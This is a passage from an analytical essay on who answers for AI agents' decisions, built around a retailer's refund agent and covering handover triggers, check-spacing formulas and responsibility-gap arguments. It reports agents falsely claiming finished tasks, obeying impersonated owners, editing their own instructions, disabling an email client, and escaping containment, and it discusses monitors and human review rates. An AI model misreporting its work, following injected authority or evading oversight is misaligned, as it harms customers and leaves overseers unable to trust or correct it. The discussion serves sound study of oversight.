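| Trigger | Example of a rule | What its author accepts |
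|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Hand over a refusal if the agent's confidence is below 95% | Up to one wrong refusal in 20 among the rest, if the confidence scores are accurate |
| Novelty | Hand over claims for products launched in the past month | That older products no longer hold surprises |
| Stakes | Hand over payments above $150 | Any single mistaken payment up to $150 |
| Irreversibility | Hand over before destroying a returned item | Mistakes that someone can still undo, if anyone notices them |
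| Drift | Stop if the share of refusals rises by a quarter within a week | A slower rise, and every wrong refusal before the alarm |

An uncertainty threshold can conflict with a boundary. The manager's agenda forbids unlawful refusals without exception. Suppose the agent refuses 300 claims a day with a confidence of 95% or more. If the scores are accurate, her threshold allows up to 15 wrongful refusals on an average day, although the boundary allows none. Customers bear those errors without having been asked whether one in 20 is acceptable. That rate may be defensible, since employees make mistakes too, but the manager has to justify it.

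The scores may not be accurate, either. In the same research, Yan built a classifier that sorts agents' tools by what they can do, and simulated rules forbidding whole categories. Of the tools that a rule should have stopped, 14% got through. Sending low-confidence cases to the user brought this down to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The classifier had made the remaining errors with high confidence, and an uncertainty trigger is not designed to catch those.

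Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the precautions people have taken. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, but one interviewee kept backups so that mistakes would be recoverable. A retailer that stores returned goods for a month before destroying them can correct a wrong refusal more easily, so it can let its agent decide more without asking.

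Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking the user if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then makes the decision, and in Anthropic's own test, reviewers of this kind caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A user who sees prompts only after repeated blocks may read them more carefully, but the published figures don't cover that case.

Handing a case to a person also leaves open what that person should decide. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second reviewed only the actions that a model had not already let through. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private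 data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% in the group that reviewed every action.

Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment, because people who choose "ask" have only decided to decide later. The experiment can't show why the rule-setters approved more. Nobody spent real money, some of that group joined after random assignment had ended, and a participant may have just liked the idea of a lounge pass. Eighteen prompts are also too few to show how one-by-one approval holds up over a working week. But the retailer's rule has the same gap. "Pass payments above $150 to an employee" settles who decides about the television, but the employee still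 needs to know what would justify a refusal.

### How far apart to place the checks

All these triggers depend on features of the case. In a long task, an early error can affect every later step, so people may also want checks at regular intervals. Li and colleagues model how far apart those checks can be.

They divide the task into decision units, for example one round in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and retries. Let p be the lowest probability that a unit comes out right, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that L units in a row all come out right is then at least p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. The designer chooses a target τ (the Greek letter tau), the lowest acceptable value of that guarantee before anyone checks the work. The longest permissible stretch, L*, is the largest whole number for which p^L is still at least τ. Taking natural logarithms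 and rounding down gives

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the division gives about 13.5, so L* is 13. The chance that all thirteen units are right is at least 51.3%, but for fourteen units that lower bound falls to 48.8%. Other values of p and τ give very different intervals.

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95 | 13 units | 2 units |
| p = 0.99 | 68 units | 10 units |

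An agent that errs once in 100 units must stop sooner under the stricter target than one that errs once in 20 under the looser target. A change in how much error people will tolerate can therefore outweigh a fivefold drop in the system's error rate.

The model also gives an upper bound on the risk over a whole task. A task of 100 units with a check every 13 has eight checks, including one at the end. Suppose a check corrects a wrong result with probability q = 0.99 and never spoils a right one. Each stretch contains an error with a probability of at most 48.7%, and the check fails to correct it 1% of the time, so the probability of an uncorrected error is at most 0.487% per stretch. The chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error uncorrected is therefore at most 1 − (1 − 0.00487)^8, or 3.83%.

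A single check at the end gives a bound of only 0.99%, but Li and colleagues warn that the bounds cannot show which schedule is safer. The 3.83% counts any check that let an error through, even if a later one repaired it, while the 0.99% counts only errors that remain after the final check. The comparison also assumes that a reviewer would correct an error among 100 units as reliably as among 13, which seems optimistic.

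The bound depends heavily on q, the probability that the checker corrects an error. If the checker corrects nine errors in ten instead of 99 in 100, the bound for the eight checks rises from 3.83% to about 33%. At 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the bound is about 99%, which guarantees almost nothing. Spotting a bad command in a stream of prompts is a different task from reviewing a stretch of work, so the same rate can't be assumed for both, but it does show that a company assumes a lot when it sets q at 0.99. Li and colleagues want organisations to measure q in the actual arrangement. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

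The remaining assumptions are also demanding. The value of p has to hold for every course the task might take, and a unit counts as right only if it has caused no irreversible harm. The units don't have to be independent, because p is conditional on the earlier ones having succeeded.

Refund claims mostly stand alone, since misreading one doesn't affect the next. The model fits better within a single claim, where the agent matches the order, reads the description, classifies the fault, applies the law and decides. If p is 0.95 for each of these five steps, the whole claim has at least a 77% chance of being right. With τ at 0.75, the agent could finish the claim before anyone checked it. With τ at 0.9, somebody would have to check after every two steps. With τ at 0.97, the formula gives 0 steps, because the agent isn't reliable enough to meet that target for even one.

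The manager can't determine the target, τ, by measuring the agent or its reviewers. Testing can provide estimates of p and q, but τ expresses how much error is acceptable, and for whom. Li and colleagues derive it from the task's "risk tolerance". At the retailer, the manager sets τ, but the customers bear the risk. A target of 0.9 is looser than it sounds, because the agent could make errors in 200 of the day's 2,000 claims before any check and still meet it. As agents improve and p approaches 1, L* grows without limit, so people will check less and less often unless they also raise τ.

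### What the system's own record cannot settle

Whoever checks the work needs something to compare it with, and the log alone may not be enough, as Li and colleagues' result about identical records showed. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same log. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that the deployment system translates into an address. If the alias points to service B, the agent changes the wrong service, but its program, its inputs and every response it receives may be the same as in a correct run. A checker can tell the two runs apart only with verified information about where the alias points.

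The result applies only where such pairs of runs can occur, which designers have to establish for each deployment, and only to verdicts that must be right every time. A monitor that reads logs can still catch much unusual behaviour. Sometimes the log contains everything the verdict depends on, as when software checks whether each payment exceeded $150. But the log doesn't show whether a customer dropped her kettle, so a drift alarm for refusals has to draw on complaints and court decisions as well as returned goods.

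Li and colleagues also prove that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever, given only the system's description. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. Li and colleagues infer that oversight has to include checks during operation. The proof relies on specially constructed programs with unlimited memory and running time, so it has little bearing on how hard a refund agent is to test. The retailer still has reason to keep checking after launch, because products, customers and frauds change.

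### The $150 cap and the fraud score

The $150 cap applies to each payment and doesn't limit the daily total. If all 2,000 requests passed the test, the agent could pay out up to $300,000 before any employee read a claim. A dishonest customer who worked out the cap could claim for three cheap items instead of one expensive one. The manager could add a daily ceiling on payments made without approval and a monthly one for each customer. Either the retailer's own software or a signed payment mandate could enforce these ceilings.

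The cap also measures only the retailer's risk. A stakes trigger for refusals would have to measure what the customer could lose, for instance by the product's price or whether she can manage without it.

Lowering the cap to $50 may not be the cautious choice, because employees would see many more claims, nearly all of them routine, and the evidence on repeated prompts suggests that they would read each one less carefully. The manager could test this by adding claims with known faults to the queue and counting how many the staff catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The planted claims should be few, because Bainbridge warned that staff will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate to keep them alert.

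The fraud threshold affects how many dishonest claims the retailer pays and how many honest customers wait for a review. Suppose that 100 of the day's 2,000 claims are dishonest, that all of them are for less than $150, that the agent pays every claim it doesn't hand over, and that fraud scores run from 0 to 100. If the agent hands over claims that score above 40, employees review 80 dishonest claims and 190 honest ones. If the threshold is 70, they review 50 dishonest claims and 38 honest ones. Raising the threshold from 40 to 70 means that the retailer pays 30 more dishonest claims, 152 fewer honest customers are delayed, and reviewing time falls from 13.5 hours to 4.4 at three minutes per claim.

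Either number could be reasonable. A manager who prefers 70 might say she would rather lose some money than treat 152 honest people as suspects every day, and a customer could understand that answer even if the retailer's owners disliked it. If 70 was the software's default threshold and she left it there, she may have to ask the software company how it chose the figure before she can explain it to customers.

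## The argument that accountability for direction stays with people

A manager who explains her fraud threshold to a customer may feel that she is doing the customer a favour, because she never saw the claim that went wrong and could not have predicted it. UNESCO's Recommendation says that people keep ultimate responsibility in such cases, but it offers no argument that would persuade her. A fuller argument needs four premises.

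1. Anyone who takes up an activity that puts others at risk has a duty, as part of that role, to guard against those harms.
2. When people delegate the activity to an automated system, guarding against the harms consists in setting, checking and revising the system's direction.
3. Delegation passes the duty on only to someone able to hold it.
4. The system cannot hold it.

If all four are true, the people who set the direction answer for what follows from it, within the scope of their role.

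Baum and colleagues defend the first two by pointing out that a driver has to guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm from the operation. These duties come with the position, without either person having to sign anything. The retailer acquired a similar duty when it began deciding refund claims, because a wrong decision deprives a customer of money she is legally owed.

Baum and colleagues use a principle from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff to connect a person's duty beforehand with what she must answer for afterwards. If she had a duty to guard against something, she is responsible for it once it has happened. After the kettle refusal, then, it is more useful to ask whether the manager's direction gave enough protection to customers with claims like this one, and whether anyone checked the results often enough, than to ask whether she foresaw or controlled that decision.

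The second premise is slightly too strong. Baum and colleagues hold that a person in this role has nothing to do beyond specifying, monitoring and refining the conditions under which her agent acts. But a retailer can also protect customers with an appeals desk, or by keeping returned goods for a month, and neither directs the agent. The argument still works if directing the agent is merely the main way to protect customers, which it is when no employee reads the refusals.

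The argument also depends on an unstated step, that the duty did not lapse, which could have happened even if it never passed to the machine. The duty remains because the retailer still decides refund claims, though it now uses software, and still puts customers at risk by doing so.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between a machine and the people responsible for it. Normally, an operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it behaves as the manual describes. A lorry driver answers for failing to use working brakes, but people look to the manufacturer if the brakes fail without warning. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use, and Matthias held that neither operator nor manufacturer can predict it, even in principle. He concluded that it would be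 wrong to hold either of them morally or legally responsible for it. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use them. As Danaher summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), fighting with systems that cannot bear responsibility would undermine the principles of just war.

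Under this argument, neither the manager nor the software company's engineers are responsible in the retailer's case. The engineers never saw the customer's description and did not choose the retailer's savings target. The agent made the decision, but blaming it makes no sense. If responsibility requires both control and foresight, nobody is responsible for the decision.

How convincing this is depends on how much control and foresight responsibility requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which restates the gap for today's agents, attributes it to users, developers, deployers and third parties all lacking complete control over what an agent does. That is true, but managers and dog owners lack complete control too, and we still hold them responsible for much of what their employees and dogs do.

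Foresight also comes in degrees. Suppose the refund agent decides 2,000 claims a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It then gets about two wrong each day, or roughly 730 a year. The manager can't know which customers will be affected, but she can know there will be hundreds and decide in advance what will happen to them. So even if the gap argument excuses her from blame for this particular refusal, she still has to explain how she prepared for refusals of this kind.

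It is harder to reply when nobody foresaw how the harm would happen. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a good care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robots adapt to each resident's preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. It is hard to find anyone who was careless.

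Porter argues that the injury is nonetheless attributable to the people who delegated the lifting, as if they had done it themselves. The robot takes a person's place with authorisation, and Porter holds that whoever delegates on those terms commits to the consequences. Merely starting something is not enough, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. This is a reasonable account of whom Tom should approach, but it needs further support, because someone persuaded by Matthias will deny that authorising a machine commits anyone to consequences nobody could foresee.

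Danaher reports that a European Commission expert group divided the responsibility gap into several. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to pay for it, nobody to give a public account of it, or nobody with a duty to prevent such harm in future. Matthias's argument is most persuasive about blame. If everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame for Tom's injury, and that does not necessarily mean anyone's arrangements were defective. Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher also discusses, goes further and thinks the demand for a responsible party is misplaced when no person is a fitting target.

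*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for those who think the gap cannot be resolved and "deflationists" for those who expect existing institutions to cope with it. Matthias now appears to see the problem as partly one of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Tackling them would not help Tom, whose care home was not avoiding anybody. He needs to know whether the home owes him an account even if nobody was at fault.

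### Whether someone without fault can owe an answer

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, treats the driver as a prime example of strict moral answerability. The word "strict" comes from law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence. A driver who told the parents that he had been driving carefully, and that the rest was no concern of his, would treat them badly even though he had driven carefully.

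Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, report David Shoemaker's theory of answerability as the main obstacle to their own view. For Shoemaker, a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, so that it would be fitting for her to re-examine how she makes such decisions and change something. If the care home's manager chose and supervised the robots flawlessly, he has nothing to change. Shoemaker also requires that the person had access to the reasons against what she did, including an opportunity to respond to them in the situation itself. In the care home case, nobody knew of any reason to stop the robot before it pulled.

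Kiener accepts that answerability requires both an ability and an opportunity to respond to reasons, but he thinks the opportunity can come before the robot acts. The care home's manager had one when he selected the robots, decided how much force they could use, and decided whether a member of staff should stay in the room. Taking precautions in those decisions would have been a response to the fact that lifting can injure people, which is the same reason that counted against what the robot did to Tom. The manager therefore had an opportunity to respond to that reason, although nobody could have anticipated the lawnmower.

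The reply depends on how one describes the harm. The manager had many chances to take precautions if it was a lifting injury, but none if it was an injury caused by an odd gesture and a lawnmower. If any harm to a resident counts as the same type of harm, he will be answerable for almost everything that happens in the building. His role narrows the choice of description somewhat, since a home that lifts frail people has to guard against lifting injuries, whatever causes them. The role less clearly covers a robot whose microphone lets a stranger overhear a resident's medical history.

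Kiener's reply is stronger because Tom does not know whether the precautions were flawless. He can find out only if someone tells him what they were and why they seemed sufficient. If the manager owed an explanation only when he was at fault, Tom would have to prove the fault before he could ask the questions that might reveal it. Shoemaker could agree that Tom may ask and still deny that the manager is responsible for the injury in any deeper sense. Kiener and Shoemaker would then disagree mainly about the word "answerable", and the manager would owe Tom his reasons on either view.

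Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) also responds to the objection that "strict moral answerability" is a contradiction in terms. The phrase would be contradictory if answering for something meant admitting to bad judgement, but a person can answer by showing that her judgement was good.

### The machine as an intervening agent

Suppose a human clerk had refused the kettle claim out of spite. Most people would blame him, and many would say that his free choice came between the manager's instructions and the customer's loss. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act, and it can break the chain of responsibility back to earlier causes. The refund agent also came between the manager and the customer, and nobody told it to refuse this claim. So the manager may seem no more responsible for the agent's refusal than she would be for the clerk's.

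To the extent that the clerk breaks the chain, he does so because he can take over the company's duty. He understands why the company owes the refund, can object to an unlawful instruction, and can explain himself afterwards. But his ability alone doesn't transfer the duty. If the company tells him to reject a third of all claims and gives him no time to read them, the duty stays with the company.

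Even when responsibility does pass to the employee, the manager keeps a duty of her own. She hired him, and she should notice if he refuses people for months. Ezio Di Nucci goes further and claims that people who delegate lose none of their responsibility for the outcome. In an example Danaher adapts from him, a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided it themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a different method should change that. If he is right, the argument doesn't need the concession in its third premise, because the managers would still be responsible even if the machine could share the duty.

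In Danaher's counterexample, two farmers disagree about how to divide a field fairly and ask an arbitrator to decide. Their decision to ask him may be entirely justified even if he divides the field badly, and the purpose of using an arbitrator is to separate the two decisions. It seems right that the farmers don't answer for how he divided the field, but this is because the arbitrator took on that decision, as the third premise requires. He answers for it, and the farmers can ask him for his reasons. The retailer's manager has no such person to refer the customer to.

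Delegating to software gives a manager more to do, in one respect, than delegating to a clerk. She can't rely on a conversation to correct the software if it misreads a rule, so she has to guard against misreadings more through the limits she sets and the results she inspects.

### Norms, ships and AI persons

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims to prove that language models trained with human feedback cannot be governed by norms, which would make the fourth premise true of all of them. Sarma argues that a norm-governed agent must treat some boundaries as prohibitions rather than weigh them against benefits, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma compares a commercial autopilot with a human pilot in a storm, when the instruments start to contradict each other. The autopilot keeps optimising on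 meaningless readings, whereas the pilot breaks off because carrying on is impermissible.

The proof depends on how developers train the models. People rank the model's outputs, a second model learns from these rankings to give each output a single score, and training then adjusts the first model to raise its expected score. Accuracy, politeness and safety all count toward that one score, so more of one can make up for less of another. A large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh even a very large penalty for crossing a boundary. If Sarma is right, the refund agent treats the ban on unlawful refusals as one heavily weighted factor, which a big enough saving could outweigh.

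The argument is weakest where it moves from training to operation. A model shaped by a single score does not necessarily compute such a score for each decision and trade every boundary against it. Natural selection also shaped human beings by something close to a single measure, reproductive success, yet some people keep their promises at great personal sacrifice. Sarma answers that optimisation only partly determines what people do, but determines everything that these models do. That claim most needs proof, and describing the training method does not prove it.

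The fourth premise doesn't need an impossibility proof. To hold the retailer's duty, the agent would have to maintain precautions for customers, give them reasons that justify its conduct, and bear some consequence if the reasons were bad. A refund agent with no money, no standing in court and no say over its own limits can't do all of this, whatever happens inside the model. That could change. Porter thinks today's systems are not moral agents, but that adaptive systems might one day act out of real concern for others and so bear a marginal share of responsibility. They would share that responsibility with the people who deployed them, as a human delegate sometimes does, rather than take it over.

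*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that personhood should be treated as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical purposes and can divide up, not as something to be found in the nature of the system. A society could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

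Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself. If the owners do not appear and pay, a court can have the ship seized and sold. The rule exists because ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks ships are conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

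This is a good solution for agents without owners, and it covers a case that the four premises do not, since a dead owner can't answer for anything. However, it provides something to seize but not an explanation. It also does little for the customer with the kettle, who already knows which company refused her. If the refund agent were a legal person, the retailer could give it a small budget and direct customers to sue it instead, and they might recover less than they do now. UNESCO's insistence on persons or "existing" legal entities looks sensible for agents whose owner is easy to find.

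### Luck and unfairness

Two retail managers might give the same agent the same instructions. One manager's agent receives an ambiguous claim about a kettle and wrongly refuses it, while the other's happens never to receive such a claim. Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgement of a person depends on something she did not control. It would be strange if only one manager were responsible when both had done exactly the same things.

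Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts luck rather than removing it. A manager's luck now lies in whether her instructions happened to anticipate the considerations that later mattered, rather than in how her agent decides a single case. They argue that she is answerable either way, but that this luck affects whether her answer will justify what she did, excuse it, or leave her open to blame.

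That seems right for direction. Both managers chose to let refusals go out unread, so either can be asked why. But only one has an angry customer, so luck still has a large influence on who has to explain herself. An auditor who examined both retailers' instructions before anything went wrong would reduce that influence. A retailer also benefits from good luck, because it keeps the savings in months when the agent meets only easy cases. It therefore has less reason to complain when it has to answer for a hard one.

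What answering involves determines whether it is unfair to demand an answer from someone who did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues list the manager's possible replies. She could show that her limits were adequate and the decision acceptable. She could concede that the instructions should have covered the case but explain why she could not reasonably have known. She could show that her role did not require her to prevent the harm, or that the agent did not cause it. If she can give none of these replies, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. None of the replies is a punishment, and a manager who took proper care should be able to give one of the first four.

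The customer's right to an answer also doesn't depend on whether the retailer can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. Otherwise, a company could reduce its obligations by buying a system that nobody understands.

Still, having to answer for a decision can harm the person who made it. A clerk's manager who has to defend her choices at a public hearing may lose a year and her next promotion, even if the hearing clears her. An organisation can bear such losses more easily than an employee can. Bovens's definition of accountability also includes judgement and possible consequences, but strict answerability gives no reason to impose consequences on someone whose answer was good. Without further argument, then, the four premises establish only that the manager must explain her reasons, and whether she should face consequences depends on what those reasons are.

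### Delegating tragic choices

Danaher accepts that delegation can open a responsibility gap, but thinks people should sometimes welcome it when they face tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious obligation. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator, and whomever they chose, they failed someone. A doctor can accept that burden, persuade herself that the choice was easy, or pass the choice to another person, who may then suffer instead. Social media companies pass on a similar burden when they employ people to look at traumatic posts so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating the choice to one could spare everyone that burden, provided that nobody then traces the outcome back to the doctor.

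Danaher restricts the proposal to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and engage with the moral trade-offs. Most of the refund agent's work falls outside it, because refunding a faulty kettle is not a tragic choice when the law determines who should get the money. Danaher also agrees that people can be responsible for the decision to delegate. But he denies that they are, or ought to be, responsible for everything that follows from it, because he thinks nobody should bear that kind of responsibility for a tragic choice.

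This point is persuasive about blame, since it would be cruel to blame a doctor for one patient's death when the only alternative was another's. It is less persuasive about whether anyone should have to explain the decision. Some defenders of algorithmic decision-making, whom Danaher cites, argue that programming a decision forces people to make its trade-offs explicit, because no system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether a system for allocating ventilators counts a patient's age. The family of an 80-year-old can reasonably ask about that decision, and the hospital can give its reasons without accepting that it did wrong.

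Danaher replies that designers could leave the weighing opaque, so that nobody has to face it. This fits badly with his own condition that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system engages with the trade-offs. It is hard to see how a hospital could be confident of that if it had chosen not to know how the system weighs them.

Danaher also acknowledges that companies could misuse his argument by describing ordinary decisions as tragic. His example of a company avoiding responsibility is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its recommendation system after the system helped advertisers place antisemitic ads. He wants open discussion before any decision is delegated, and social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. Victims would receive money from these funds, but not an explanation of why anyone had thought the system fit to decide.

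### Pushing responsibility upstream

In August 2026, reports of AI agents escaping containment and breaking into other systems prompted a different objection. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people are too quick to blame whoever comes earlier in the chain. He relies on promise theory, which models cooperation between independent actors and holds that no agent can make promises on behalf of another. He argues that the receiver is therefore responsible for what it accepts. A catcher can always drop a ball, although we tend to think the thrower determines whether it reaches its target. Similarly, a language model may recommend refusing a refund, but the agent software that receives the recommendation determines whether it is acted on.

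Burgess would let responsibility extend to AI agents where tracing it to a person becomes impractical. He can imagine people treating the agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and later as responsible individuals.

Burgess's basic rule is a useful reminder that the manager cannot promise that the agent will never refuse a lawful claim, because its behaviour is not entirely up to her. But she can promise to set limits, read a sample of refusals every week and switch the agent off if too many are wrong, which is all the four premises require of her. Burgess also gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility" for it, and says that negligent policies could shift the balance of blame. He is therefore closer to the argument's conclusion than his language suggests, at least where the people who set the direction also own the agent.

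Burgess's principle gives an odd result for outsiders. If receivers are responsible for what they accept, then the customer, who is downstream of everyone else, may be responsible for having bought her kettle from that shop. Burgess avoids this by adding that the agent must shield users from harm and clean up any mess that involves third parties. But that is a duty to guard others against the risks of one's activity, much like the one in the first premise, and it doesn't follow from a rule about who can promise what.

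### How far the conclusion reaches

The first premise holds up against these objections, and so does the second if it is amended to allow for other precautions. The third, if anything, understates the case, because even human delegates rarely relieve a manager of all responsibility. The fourth is true of current systems but may not stay true. The conclusion holds, with limits on who has to answer, for what, and with what consequences.

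A person's role limits what they have to answer for. In another of Porter's cases, a 17-year-old called Morgan uses a research robot for an essay on the Holocaust. Without being asked, the robot gives graphic accounts of experiments on children and prints pictures, and Morgan has flashbacks for weeks. Porter counts Morgan among the people who delegated to the robot, which makes the harm partly attributable to its victim. The duty-based argument avoids this because a pupil writing an essay has not taken up an activity that puts others at risk, whereas a company that supplies research robots to schoolchildren has.

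The argument also doesn't determine who pays. Baum and colleagues note that strict answerability identifies parties people can press claims against, but leaves liability and remedy as separate questions. Others can be answerable alongside the manager, since the software company has its own duty to supply a system that people can oversee.

Baum and colleagues include the decision whether to deploy the agent in this duty, so the duty begins before the agent handles its first claim. This changes what follows from Matthias's point about prediction. A manager who cannot find out how her agent treats ambiguous claims has a reason not to give it those claims. If she lets it decide them anyway, she has to explain, among other things, why she did so without being able to predict the result.

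## How accountability divides when several parties set the direction

The retailer's manager may not be able to predict how her agent will treat ambiguous claims, because she didn't build it. The software company trained it and decided which settings she could change. Both directed the agent, so when it refuses the kettle refund, each can blame the other with some justification.

### Layers of instruction

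*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such layers fit together in a working system. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing and trying to break AI agents that ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and other tools. The provider supplies the model and shapes the agent through training and system-level constraints. The owner sets the agent up, writes its instruction files, grants its permissions and can withdraw them. Anyone else who talks to the agent is a non-owner and has no authority over its settings.

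The refund agent has similar layers.

| Party | What it sets | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The model's training, the default fraud threshold, which settings are open to the retailer | What the law requires of a seller |
| Retailer | The 10% target, the ban, the $150 rule, the data the agent may use | The training, and any setting the software company has locked |
| Customer | Which claim the agent works on, and how she describes the fault | Any of the rules |

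These layers work only if the agent can tell who is giving an instruction. In the experiment, some agents obeyed non-owners, and people could impersonate an owner. If the kettle customer claimed to be the manager and ordered a $900 payment, she would answer for the lie. But the retailer and the software company would have to explain why a sentence in a refund request could override the $150 rule.

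OpenClaw also lets agents edit their own instruction files, so the owner may not have written every line in them. The researchers had given the agents unrestricted access to the command line. They were looking for failures, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

Providers' terms of service don't follow these layers closely. The consumer terms that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 make the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". The user also promises that directing Claude, the company's AI model, to act will not break the law. Holding users responsible for inputs is fair, since those are their part of the direction, but the actions also depend on training that users can neither see nor alter.

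Accountability also divides within the retailer. Baum and colleagues observe that an employer's policy, a funder's conditions or a regulation can restrict what someone writes into an agenda, so the agenda partly reflects constraints its writer did not choose. If head office imposed the 10% target, the manager can explain how she tried to meet it fairly, but head office has to explain why it chose that number.

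### Four ways the direction can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where they arise between writing the agenda and reading the results, and any of the four could lead to the same refused refund.

Specification fails when the agenda is incomplete or unsuited to the job. The retailer's original direction was incomplete because it did not require the agent to stop before refusing a claim on the basis of a hurried description. The manager answers for this, since she could have written a better agenda.

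Suppose she did write an agenda, including the rule that the agent must pass on any refusal that depends on an ambiguous description. Translation fails if the system doesn't turn her words into something the agent can use. Perhaps the settings page can't store a rule about ambiguity and reduces it to "pass on descriptions shorter than five words", so the agent doesn't pass on a customer's ambiguous twelve-word description. A correction that took a week to reach the agent would also be a translation failure. The software company answers for both failures because it designed the route from the agenda to the agent.

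Compliance fails when the agent receives the rule intact but doesn't follow it. For example, the agent might record that the description fits both a fault and damage, then refuse anyway. The software company answers for this failure too. Baum and colleagues think the evidence from deployed agents shows this failure most clearly. They cite Shapira and colleagues, whose agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

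Inspection fails when nobody compares the results with the agenda. If the agent wrongly refused thirty other kettle claims that month and the manager never looked at the refusals, she answers for the thirty-first. But if the software's log showed only "damaged by customer", with no description and no way to count refusals by product, she could hardly have found the pattern. The software company would then have to explain why it sold her a system she couldn't check.

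All four look the same to the customer, and the two companies have opposite interests in the diagnosis. The software company will say that "ambiguous" was too vague, which would make this a specification failure. The manager will say that the agent ignored a clear rule. Running the same claim again with a more precise rule would help identify the cause. If the agent then passes the claim to an employee, the wording was probably at fault, though one could still ask why the software needed wording that few managers would think of.

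Baum and colleagues assign translation and compliance to the provider because both depend on how the system is built. This gives deployers slightly too little responsibility, since they often build part of the system themselves. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting emails. To protect confidential information, it disabled its email client without properly verifying that the information was gone. The model's provider had trained a system that reacted disproportionately, but the people who set up the agent had not given it the tool it needed. It seems better to assign responsibility according to who could have changed the part that failed than according to who is called the provider or the deployer.

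Accountability also depends on what each party knew. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out well-defined sub-tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. If the software company had told the manager about such a weakness, she was wrong to rely on the ambiguity rule. If the company knew but didn't tell her, it is more accountable than she is.

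### Sharing an answer and dividing a bill

Baum and colleagues think responsibility is "not a pie", so one party having more of it does not leave less for the others. Suppose an investigation finds that the software company's log was hard to read and that the manager never tried to read it. On their view, the manager and the software company are each fully answerable for the refusal, rather than one being 60% responsible and the other 40%.

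Once the retailer has paid the customer her $90, the software company doesn't owe her another $90. But one party's explanation doesn't replace the other's. The manager can say why refusals went out unread, but only the software company can say why its model treated "stopped working after I filled it" as a sign of damage, and whether the company knew this could happen.

A more cautious view is that each party answers fully for its own direction, but not for the whole harm. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the software company still needs reasons good enough to justify exposing customers to wrongful refusals, and it can't show that it has them by pointing out that the retailer did worse.

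If everyone is answerable, each party can tell the person complaining to ask someone else, as when a shop blames the manufacturer and the manufacturer blames the shop. Political scientists call a version of this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them to account.

In principle, dividing responsibility into shares that must add up to 100% makes the problem worse, because the software company can reduce its own share by shifting blame to the retailer. It gains nothing from this if each party owes a full answer. Even if the retailer never read the refusals, the software company would still have to explain why the log was so hard to read.

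In practice, though, the customer has one complaint and limited patience, and each company that owes her a full answer can stay silent and hope the other responds first. Baum and colleagues treat this as a governance problem of deciding the order in which people put their demands to the answerable parties. They consider it tractable because the responsibility already exists and only needs administering. That seems too quick, since many responsibilities exist that nobody ever enforces. Their account also excludes systems with several principals, where the order of demands is hardest to settle.

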